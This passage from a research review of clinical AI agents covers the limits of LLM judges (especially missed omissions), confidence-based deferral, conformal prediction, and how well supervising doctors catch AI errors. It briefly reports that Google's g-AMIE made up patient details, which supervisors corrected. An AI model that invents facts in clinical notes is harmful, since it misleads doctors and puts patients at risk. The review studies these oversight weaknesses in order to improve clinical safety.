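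However, the jury received the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning for each patient and judged how well another diagnosis matched them. This is suitable for a benchmark, but it is much easier than deciding whether a new patient's diagnosis is right when nobody knows the answer yet.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, studied what would change if a hospital used an AI judge instead of experts to evaluate clinical texts. They used German hospital documents and, for each task, one of the open-weight models that agreed best with the experts. The judge's rating differed from the experts' in 57.2% of cases, and it picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. It rated reports as more accurate and more succinct than the experts did. In letters to patients, it caught 90% of the errors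 that experts considered major or critical, but only by raising many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues think such judges can select texts for experts to review but shouldn't work alone.

Williams and colleagues studied answers to questions from Rwandan health workers and found that the best AI judge matched local clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. A weighted jury matched them on five. None of the judges detected demographic bias in any of roughly 3,000 answers, although clinicians saw it in some.

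### Errors of omission

An AI judge can compare a false statement with the record, but an omission leaves no text to compare. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete and correct. In the other, the researchers had removed, added or altered a fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5.

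Eight versions of an AI judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered something in a note, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed something. Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes, both complete and incomplete, but didn't make it much better at telling them apart. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem either.

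The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked whether each one was in the note. This replaces an open question about what is missing with a series of specific ones. The best version found 36.9% of the omissions and flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewing physicians also missed most omissions, catching between a quarter and a third, but they caught other errors at about the same rate.

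This may explain why Ghafouri's judges did so well on skipped laboratory checks. MedAgentBench's tasks specify which result the agent should look up, so the judge can check for it. For an open diagnosis, the judge has no such list. If an agent's explanation left out a decisive result, as in the case of the four-year-old, a judge that read only the explanation would have no reason to flag an error.

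Even when an AI judge correctly calls an answer incomplete, it may identify the wrong omission. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer to a pregnant patient about exercise. A clinician marked it incomplete because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge marked it incomplete because it didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. When judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. The judges would also have saved clinicians almost no work, because to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

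This also helps explain a seemingly contradictory result from Williams and colleagues, who found that judges were better at recognising omissions than irrelevant content. They compared the scores that judges and clinicians gave for omissions, and two raters can give the same score with different omissions in mind.

Software built to detect omissions does better than a general LLM judge. *OmitEHR* (2026) compares a dedicated omission detector with an LLM judge on 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten most likely omissions for each summary. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of the detector's suggestions and 6.8% of the judge's.

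### Do judges favour related models?

One of MIRA's referees worried that judges based on GPT-4o would favour an agent that also ran on GPT-4o. Philipp and colleagues seem to confirm this sort of bias. Four of the five models that marked their own answers gave them scores 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated models did. But a model that marks every answer generously would produce the same result, so this comparison doesn't separate favouritism from general leniency.

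Studies with better controls find less favouritism towards related models. Rouillard and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and found that judges favoured models from their own company by at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. In Ghafouri's study, an apparent preference for related agents disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the type of error.

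Pakull and colleagues found a broader bias towards text written by a model in all six AI judges they tested. Experts preferred the discharge summary written by a human in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge chosen to replace them did so in only 66.3%. Some judges were more biased than the model that had written the text, so a preference for their own writing doesn't fully explain the result. A benchmark that compares agents with doctors on written answers could therefore favour the agents whichever judge it uses.

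Li and colleagues point out that related models also share gaps in knowledge, which tests of favouritism can't detect. If an agent fails to recognise that an enzyme level normal for an adult is alarming in a child, a judge from the same family may miss it too and approve the diagnosis without any favouritism.

### Which checks to give to rules, models and people

Ordinary software should do every check that someone can write down as an exact rule, such as whether the patient number matches, whether the agent looked up the laboratory result before ordering, and whether the order it reports exists. Software applies these rules the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. It should also check for misreported values where possible. The checker caught twice as many of these as the judges did, and a better one could compare every number in an agent's answer with the record.

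A judge is more useful when the check depends on meaning. The judges caught nearly all of the valid codes that were for the wrong test or drug, while the checker caught none, because such a code looks wrong only when compared with the request. To do this, the judges need the EHR's responses and, where one exists, a list of specific items to look for.

Doctors still have to decide whether the agent considered the right diseases and gave each finding the right weight. No study here shows that a judge can do this without a reference diagnosis. Someone also has to check the judge, and reading a random sample of the runs it passed is inefficient. In the example above, only 12 of the 9,219 unflagged runs are faulty, so a doctor who read 500 of them would have about an even chance of finding no faulty runs. A hospital would learn more by planting known errors in copies of its own trajectories, as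 Ghafouri did, and counting how many the judge catches.

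## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

If a doctor has to review every diagnosis an agent makes, the agent saves little time. A hospital would rather have the agent diagnose the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to a doctor, but this works only if the agent is more accurate when it is more confident.

Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 cases wrong. If it defers the 30 cases it is least sure of, and 18 of those are errors, 12 errors remain among the other 70 answers, and the error rate falls from 30% to 17%. Deferring 30 cases at random would remove only about nine errors and leave the rate at about 30%.

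The hospital can move the threshold. The first two rows below come from the example, and the others extend it with invented numbers.

| Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases deferred | Deferred although the agent was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 12 | 17% | 30 | 12 |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 80 | 51 |

A risk-coverage curve, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls it, plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. As the agent answers fewer cases, the clinic has to do more reviews to catch each additional error. Cutting the number of answers from 70 to 50 adds 20 reviews and catches seven errors, while cutting it from 50 to 20 adds 30 reviews and catches four. Deferred patients also wait longer.

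Deferral only requires an agent to rank its wrong answers mostly below its right ones. Calibration is a stricter requirement, because the confidence figures themselves have to be accurate. An agent that reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A hospital could still set a threshold that separates the two groups, but a doctor who read "98%" beside a diagnosis would be badly misled.

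### Where the confidence signal comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, but models tend to give the same few high scores. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, found that a small model gave a score of either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of its cases. If a hospital wants to accept the most confident half of the answers and send the rest to a doctor, the cut-off falls within a large group of cases with the same score, and the choice of which of them to send is random. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain scans, cites audits in which mean confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

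Software can also read the probability the model assigned to each word of its diagnosis, or run the whole case several times and check whether the diagnoses agree. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on 551 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, using an agent adapted from MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers. It measured each signal by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

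Agreement across five runs best predicted whether the agent was right, with an AUC of 0.86. The absence of hedging words in its reasoning had an AUC of 0.79, and word probability had 0.75. The density of medical terms in the reasoning had an AUC of 0.43, so answers with more jargon were, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong.

With a threshold of 0.90 on the agreement score, the agent kept 272 cases and got three wrong. It deferred 279, including 49 of its 52 errors, so a doctor would review between five and six cases for every error found. Using five runs per case also takes about five times as much computing as using one. The number of errors in the kept group fell to one with ten runs and rose to seven with three.

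Agreement across repeated runs doesn't reveal an error when the agent makes the same mistake every time, just as copies of one model in a team can all agree on a wrong answer. On VivaBench, a harder set of published cases, the AUC fell to 0.72. In one case, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient's high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

Two groups have since tried to get a comparable signal from a single run. Qiu and colleagues hide the agent's diagnosis and reasoning, show the same model only the history, examination and test results, and ask whether this evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. Software reads the model's probabilities for five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", rather than a written answer. It then corrects for the model's general preference for some levels and averages them into one score. Bao and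 colleagues instead ask their system, Decision2Care, for the probability that its diagnosis is correct.

| Signal | Runs per case | Correct, all cases | Share kept | Correct, kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability (Qiu and colleagues) | 1 | 84.0% | 50% | 89.8% |
| Sufficient evidence (Qiu and colleagues) | 1 | 84.0% | 50% | 98.9% |
| Decision2Care's confidence (Bao and colleagues) | 1 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 98.5% |
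| Agreement (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 | 90.6% | 49.4% | 98.9% |

*All three studies used overlapping sets of patients from MIMIC-IV.*

One run seems to be enough for these patients, but the agent can still misinterpret sufficient evidence. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, with an ambiguous ultrasound. The evidence scored 0.853, high enough to skip review, but the agent diagnosed biliary colic, which is gallstone pain without inflammation. The agent diagnosed the patient correctly in its other four runs, so comparing runs would have exposed the problem.

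Another option is to train a separate predictor on past trajectories whose outcomes are known. *MedTRACE* (2026) describes an agent with a learned confidence formula that combines the probability of the leading diagnosis, how much of the relevant evidence the agent has gathered, how well that evidence supports the diagnosis, and how much contradicts it. The case goes to a human if the confidence is too low, the contradictions are too strong, or the agent runs out of steps. The advantage of using trajectories is that they contain warning signs missing from the final answer, such as a test the agent never ordered. However, there is much less evidence for this approach in diagnosis than for repeated runs, and a predictor trained on one hospital's cases may learn patterns that don't hold at another.

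### A set of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and wants 90% coverage, meaning the set should contain the right diagnosis for at least 90% of new patients.

1. For each past case, it notes the probability that the agent gave to the correct diagnosis.
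2. It sorts these from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.08.
3. For a new patient, it lists every disease to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.08.

If the agent gives appendicitis 0.70, diverticulitis 0.15 and a kidney stone 0.10, the prediction set contains all three. A set with one diagnosis can count as an answer, and a larger set as a reason to defer. This works even if the agent's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but the sets get larger.

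The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the past cases. It is also an average over all patients, so a change in the mix of diseases can break it even if the agent performs exactly as before on each disease. Suppose the set contains the right diagnosis for 92% of patients with common diseases and 52% of those with rare ones:

```
local hospital,   5% rare    0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90
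referral centre, 50% rare    0.50 × 0.92 + 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.72
```

Real shifts in patient data can reduce coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, far more. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their coverage fell from 97% on the original data to between 22% and 25% on hospital records from MIMIC, against a target of 90%. Two of the models returned a single answer for nearly every patient, so the size of the set did not show that the predictions had become unreliable. These were simple statistical models, but a diagnostic agent's guarantee would rest on the same assumption that new patients resemble those used for calibration.

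Some methods partly address the loss of coverage when new cases differ from past ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new one, which improved coverage on a general knowledge exam. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a method that adjusts over time restored coverage in a COVID-19 case study but made the prediction sets much less informative.

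Ordinary thresholds have the same weakness. Qiu and colleagues tested their sufficiency score on 181 patients with one of two liver cancers, using complete records from before the operation. The model kept half the cases and was right in 98.9% of them. In a larger group of 514, where the rarer bile duct cancer was more common, accuracy on the kept cases fell to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the software that compares the wording of diagnoses raised the share of cases kept from 62.6% to 73.9% without improving accuracy on those cases.

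A hospital therefore has to test its threshold on its own patients. Qiu and colleagues propose accepting an agent's answers only if the plausible lower limit of their accuracy on local cases is at least 95%. If the threshold keeps the agent's answers for 150 of 300 local cases, at most three of them can be wrong, or none if the target is 98%. If a single run fails the test, the hospital tries agreement across five runs, and if that also fails, doctors review every case. In 200 simulated trials, a single run passed 98% of the time on the MIMIC-IV emergency cases. On VivaBench it never passed, even with the target lowered to 90%, and neither a larger model nor five runs changed that.

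### When the right answer isn't there

Researchers can also test whether a model recognises that it can't know the answer, for example by removing the correct option from an exam question. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which reduced some models' accuracy by more than a third. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, did the same with 23 models that had to answer without written reasoning. In a separate test, they kept the correct option and added an option to abstain. Most of the models, including some of the most accurate, had trouble with both tests.

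In *CLEAR* (2026), only four of 17 models responded logically to an added "I don't know" option, which should reduce wrong answers. Some of the others gave more wrong answers with the option than without it.

Such questions are artificial, since exams nearly always include the right answer and models have learned to answer as if it is there. But a diagnostic agent can also face a case where the right answer isn't among its options. DeepRare, for example, can list only rare diseases, so it cannot give the correct diagnosis when a patient has a common illness.

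Testing models on cases with patient facts deleted is closer to clinical practice. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information that human annotators usually rated as essential. When a model abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tried this with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, by cutting the second half of a user's last message about a health question. A good reply would ask for the missing details or qualify its advice. Many of the cuts removed nothing important, so the most useful results come from 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that clinical information was missing. One independent clinician found 46% of these replies appropriate and another found 68% appropriate. A panel of four AI judges approved 79%,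 so a test scored only by AI would have made the models look safer than the clinicians thought. These percentages are rough because there were so few replies.

An agent has an advantage over a model taking an exam because it can gather missing information. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with the patient's history withheld, so the simulated patient could make things up. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement across runs also fell sharply, as a measure of confidence should when accuracy drops. Word probability barely changed, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy fell. Word probability still ranked answers fairly well, but a threshold set on good records would have let through many more errors on bad ones.

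Decision2Care responded better to missing or altered information. Without the patient's history, it kept 35.1% of cases, down from 49.7%, and 97.5% of those were correct. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it kept only 4.2% of cases, but about one in six of those diagnoses was wrong.

### How often leading models guess

General-purpose models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in six fields including health, measures the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

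The guessing rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4% at medium effort. A low rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. A model that knows 90 of 100 facts and guesses wrongly on half of the rest makes five errors, while one that knows 40 and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest makes six. But a model that rarely guesses is a better starting point for an agent that has to defer, provided that this tendency carries over from factual questions to diagnosis.

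### Do tools add unearned confidence?

Searching can make an agent more accurate but also more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions: without tools, with tools, and after training to use them.

| Task and tool | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
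|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, search (NQ) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Factual questions, search (HotpotQA) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Mathematics, running code (MATH-500) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy text that search returns, which can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas code gives definite feedback. This is plausible, but the untrained model also solved fewer mathematics problems with code than without it (48.6% against 63.4%), so its confidence may have fallen partly because it was doing worse. The model has only 3 billion parameters, and the tasks aren't medical. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, cites other work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

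Training can make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for correct answers and penalised wrong ones by the square of the stated confidence, so the penalty for an error at 90% confidence was nine times that for one at 30%. This cut calibration error by up to 68% and made the agents better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

In diagnosis, many tools return facts about the patient, and the confidence these add seems more likely to be justified. Bao and colleagues recorded Decision2Care's list of diseases before and after its tests. The results moved the correct disease to the top in 22.7% of cases and moved it out of first place in only 0.7%. But misleading results can also raise confidence. In each of Decision2Care's four confident errors, an imaging report raised its confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7, the threshold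 for skipping review.

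## Does a supervising doctor catch the mistakes?

Most of the safeguards described so far leave the final decision to a doctor, whether the agent defers a case, a judge raises an alarm, or the software holds an order for approval. People usually assume that a doctor's review makes an unreliable system safe enough to use, which is true only if the doctor rejects the agent's wrong answers without also rejecting its right ones.

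### How many errors do doctors catch?

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an agent that searches guidelines and a textbook, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

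The study's counts also show how well the doctors worked as a check on CORA:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer was right | Doctor's final answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

The doctors caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, about a third. In 44 of the 92, the doctor had also been wrong before seeing CORA's answer, and the final answer was wrong in all 44. The doctors also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. They were more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than if they had accepted everything it suggested, which would have given an accuracy of 87.5%.

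Unlike real supervisors, the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. But a hospital can't assume that supervisors will recognise an error in a case they would have got wrong themselves.

### Planting wrong advice

AI advice is usually right, so researchers often plant errors to have enough to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the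 recommendations.

The doctors given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given some flawed advice did so in 76.1%. The second figure includes three cases where the advice was sound. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

So 20 hours of training didn't fully protect the doctors. The trial can't show whether training helped at all, because everyone had it. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* does report this effect in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, where wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

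The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. Some trials found that experience made little difference to how much doctors gained from AI, but the advice in those trials was mostly right. Experience may matter more when a doctor has to recognise that the advice is wrong.

A warning beside each recommendation may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had AI training. They all received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average verdict of three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

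The result is promising for an inexpensive measure, but other models can probably spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. The models could approve a mistake that they all share.

There is some evidence that doctors in ordinary practice don't simply copy an AI's assessment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessment usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, so the trial doesn't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

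### Why can a doctor with AI do worse than the AI alone?

In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases each. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

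One explanation is that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. The doctors pasted in the case, and the model gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs, and criticised both. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with this system. The model alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

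The improvement over Goh's trial suggests that a better interface helps, though the doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Prompting can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's users didn't have to write any prompts and still did worse than CORA. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 generalist doctors to write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone, and those who sent the AI more messages didn't do better.

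Judging from the chat logs, there seems to be a simpler reason: doctors often left out good advice from GPT-5.4. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the AI's. Some of these omissions may not be mistakes, since the scoring was strict about completeness and a doctor might not write down routine counselling that they would give anyway.

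Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy.

Doctors therefore both ignore good advice and accept bad advice, and which does more harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. CORA was right in seven out of eight decisions. Doctors kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer after incorrect advice 17 times. In the trials with planted errors, where half the advice was wrong, trusting the AI too much was the bigger danger. Error counts don't measure severity, though, so the 17 errors could have done more harm than the 61.

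### Four ways to supervise

| Form of oversight | What the doctor has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Check each message or order as the agent works | Needs a doctor available throughout |
| Review a finished summary | Read, edit and approve the agent's note later | The doctor may not see what the agent failed to ask |
| Review flagged cases | Take over when the agent is unsure or a checker raises an alarm | Confident errors never reach the doctor |
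| Diagnose first | Commit to an answer before seeing the agent's | The doctor does the whole job every time |

Doctors closely supervise Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over. The doctor then reads the whole conversation and writes a summary for the patient. This gives the doctor many chances to notice a problem, but the number of patients who can use Mo depends on how many doctors are supervising it.

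Reviewing only flagged cases saves the most time. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should handle the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to radiologists, who would see its opinion only when they are unsure themselves. As with any deferral, safety depends on the confidence threshold.

Doctors can be asked to diagnose first so that the AI's answer doesn't shape theirs. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better overall than those who diagnosed first (85% against 82%), a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points, as one would expect when the AI is usually right. The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether diagnosing first protects doctors from bad advice. CORA's users also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers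 that CORA contradicted.

The order can also affect the AI. When the doctor went first, the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, with instructions to ignore them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that partly repeats the doctor's answers is a poor check on them. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone before showing it the doctor's answers.

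*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of doctors working with AI. Teams did better when doctors considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when cases passed from doctor to AI or from AI to doctor. Even so, teams outperformed both the doctor alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

### Google's test of delayed review

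Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested the second form of oversight with g-AMIE, a version of the company's diagnostic chatbot AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A second agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a differential diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

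Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each one, g-AMIE, an early-career primary care doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors didn't know which of them had conducted each interview. g-AMIE ranked the right condition first in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

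The supervisors approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. But independent doctors judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only four scenarios and made it worse in 13. The supervisors improved more diagnoses when a human had done the interview, 12 for the early-career doctors and 10 for the other group. Those diagnoses were worse to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

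Supervisors often added tests or more urgent care, and their edits improved the follow-up recommendations. The researchers also found that supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. g-AMIE's mistakes can affect its diagnoses. In one case, it overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. At that rate, doctors who could do 60 consultations a day could instead supervise about 100 g-AMIE cases. This gain is much smaller than a hospital might expect from a system that does the whole interview and writes the note. The supervisors also found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

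The study probably underestimates what supervisors could do, because they had no training in this kind of review and couldn't contact the patient directly. The doctors who judged the supervisors' edits may also have disagreed with those edits for reasons of style or local practice. But the results give little support to the idea that having a doctor sign a finished note makes the diagnosis more accurate.

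### Do reasons and citations help doctors reject wrong advice?

An explanation gives a doctor something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the CORA study, doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
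| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Nearly all the doctors resisted a wrong answer when the sources seemed not to support it, but about two-thirds gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source on the right topic that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no source.

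This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Every doctor saw citations, so there is no comparison with uncited answers. The doctors also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and assigned explanations at random. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step format clearly improved accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over no AI.

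Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their results support this in comparison with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis.

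GPT-4 was also correct more often when it used the step-by-step format (80%, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list). The format's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. With 20 cases, each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so the figures for wrong advice are rough.

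The poor result for the list is surprising, because listing alternatives is standard medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. This would be a problem for agents like DeepRare, whose main output is a list of five.

Other experiments also give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations didn't undo the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues propose showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, which would at least point the doctor to the right question.

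### Can doctors keep the skills they need?

A doctor who relies on AI every day may get worse at the work they are supposed to supervise. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

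*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI software. It measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
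| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the other study. Also, most doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations, which may be too few for skills to fade.

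Spotting a growth on a screen is different from working out why a patient is confused. None of these studies measured whether doctors get worse at diagnostic reasoning after years of reading an agent's conclusions. A hospital could find out by having its doctors diagnose some cases without AI each year and tracking their accuracy.

### What someone in the room can notice

Human review has worked well in some settings. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support for the radiologists who read mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44%. The radiologists could see the images themselves and check what the AI had marked.

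Most of the experiments with language models removed this sort of advantage by giving the doctors and the AI the same written case. The doctors could contribute only their knowledge and judgement, the areas where current models are strongest. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol points out that text-only systems like MIRA and AMIE also miss the patient's tone of voice and body language. A patient may answer yes to every question because they haven't understood any of them. An agent that receives only the typed answers can't detect this, and neither can a second model checking its work.

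Such errors are in the evidence itself, so a doctor can catch them only by seeing the patient. A supervisor who reads g-AMIE's note hours later has the same text that g-AMIE had. Reviewing the note without ever meeting the patient saves time, but it omits the one check that only a human can currently provide.

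## What has been shown with real patients?

Real patients, unlike written cases, can get worse while waiting for a result or spend a week worrying about a cancer they don't have. The strongest of three recent studies is a randomised trial in Kenya, which compared patients whose clinicians had an AI tool with patients whose clinicians didn't. Google's study of real patients in a Boston clinic had no comparison group. The third study, which tested a certified diagnostic tool, had one but used written cases.

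### Which outcomes matter

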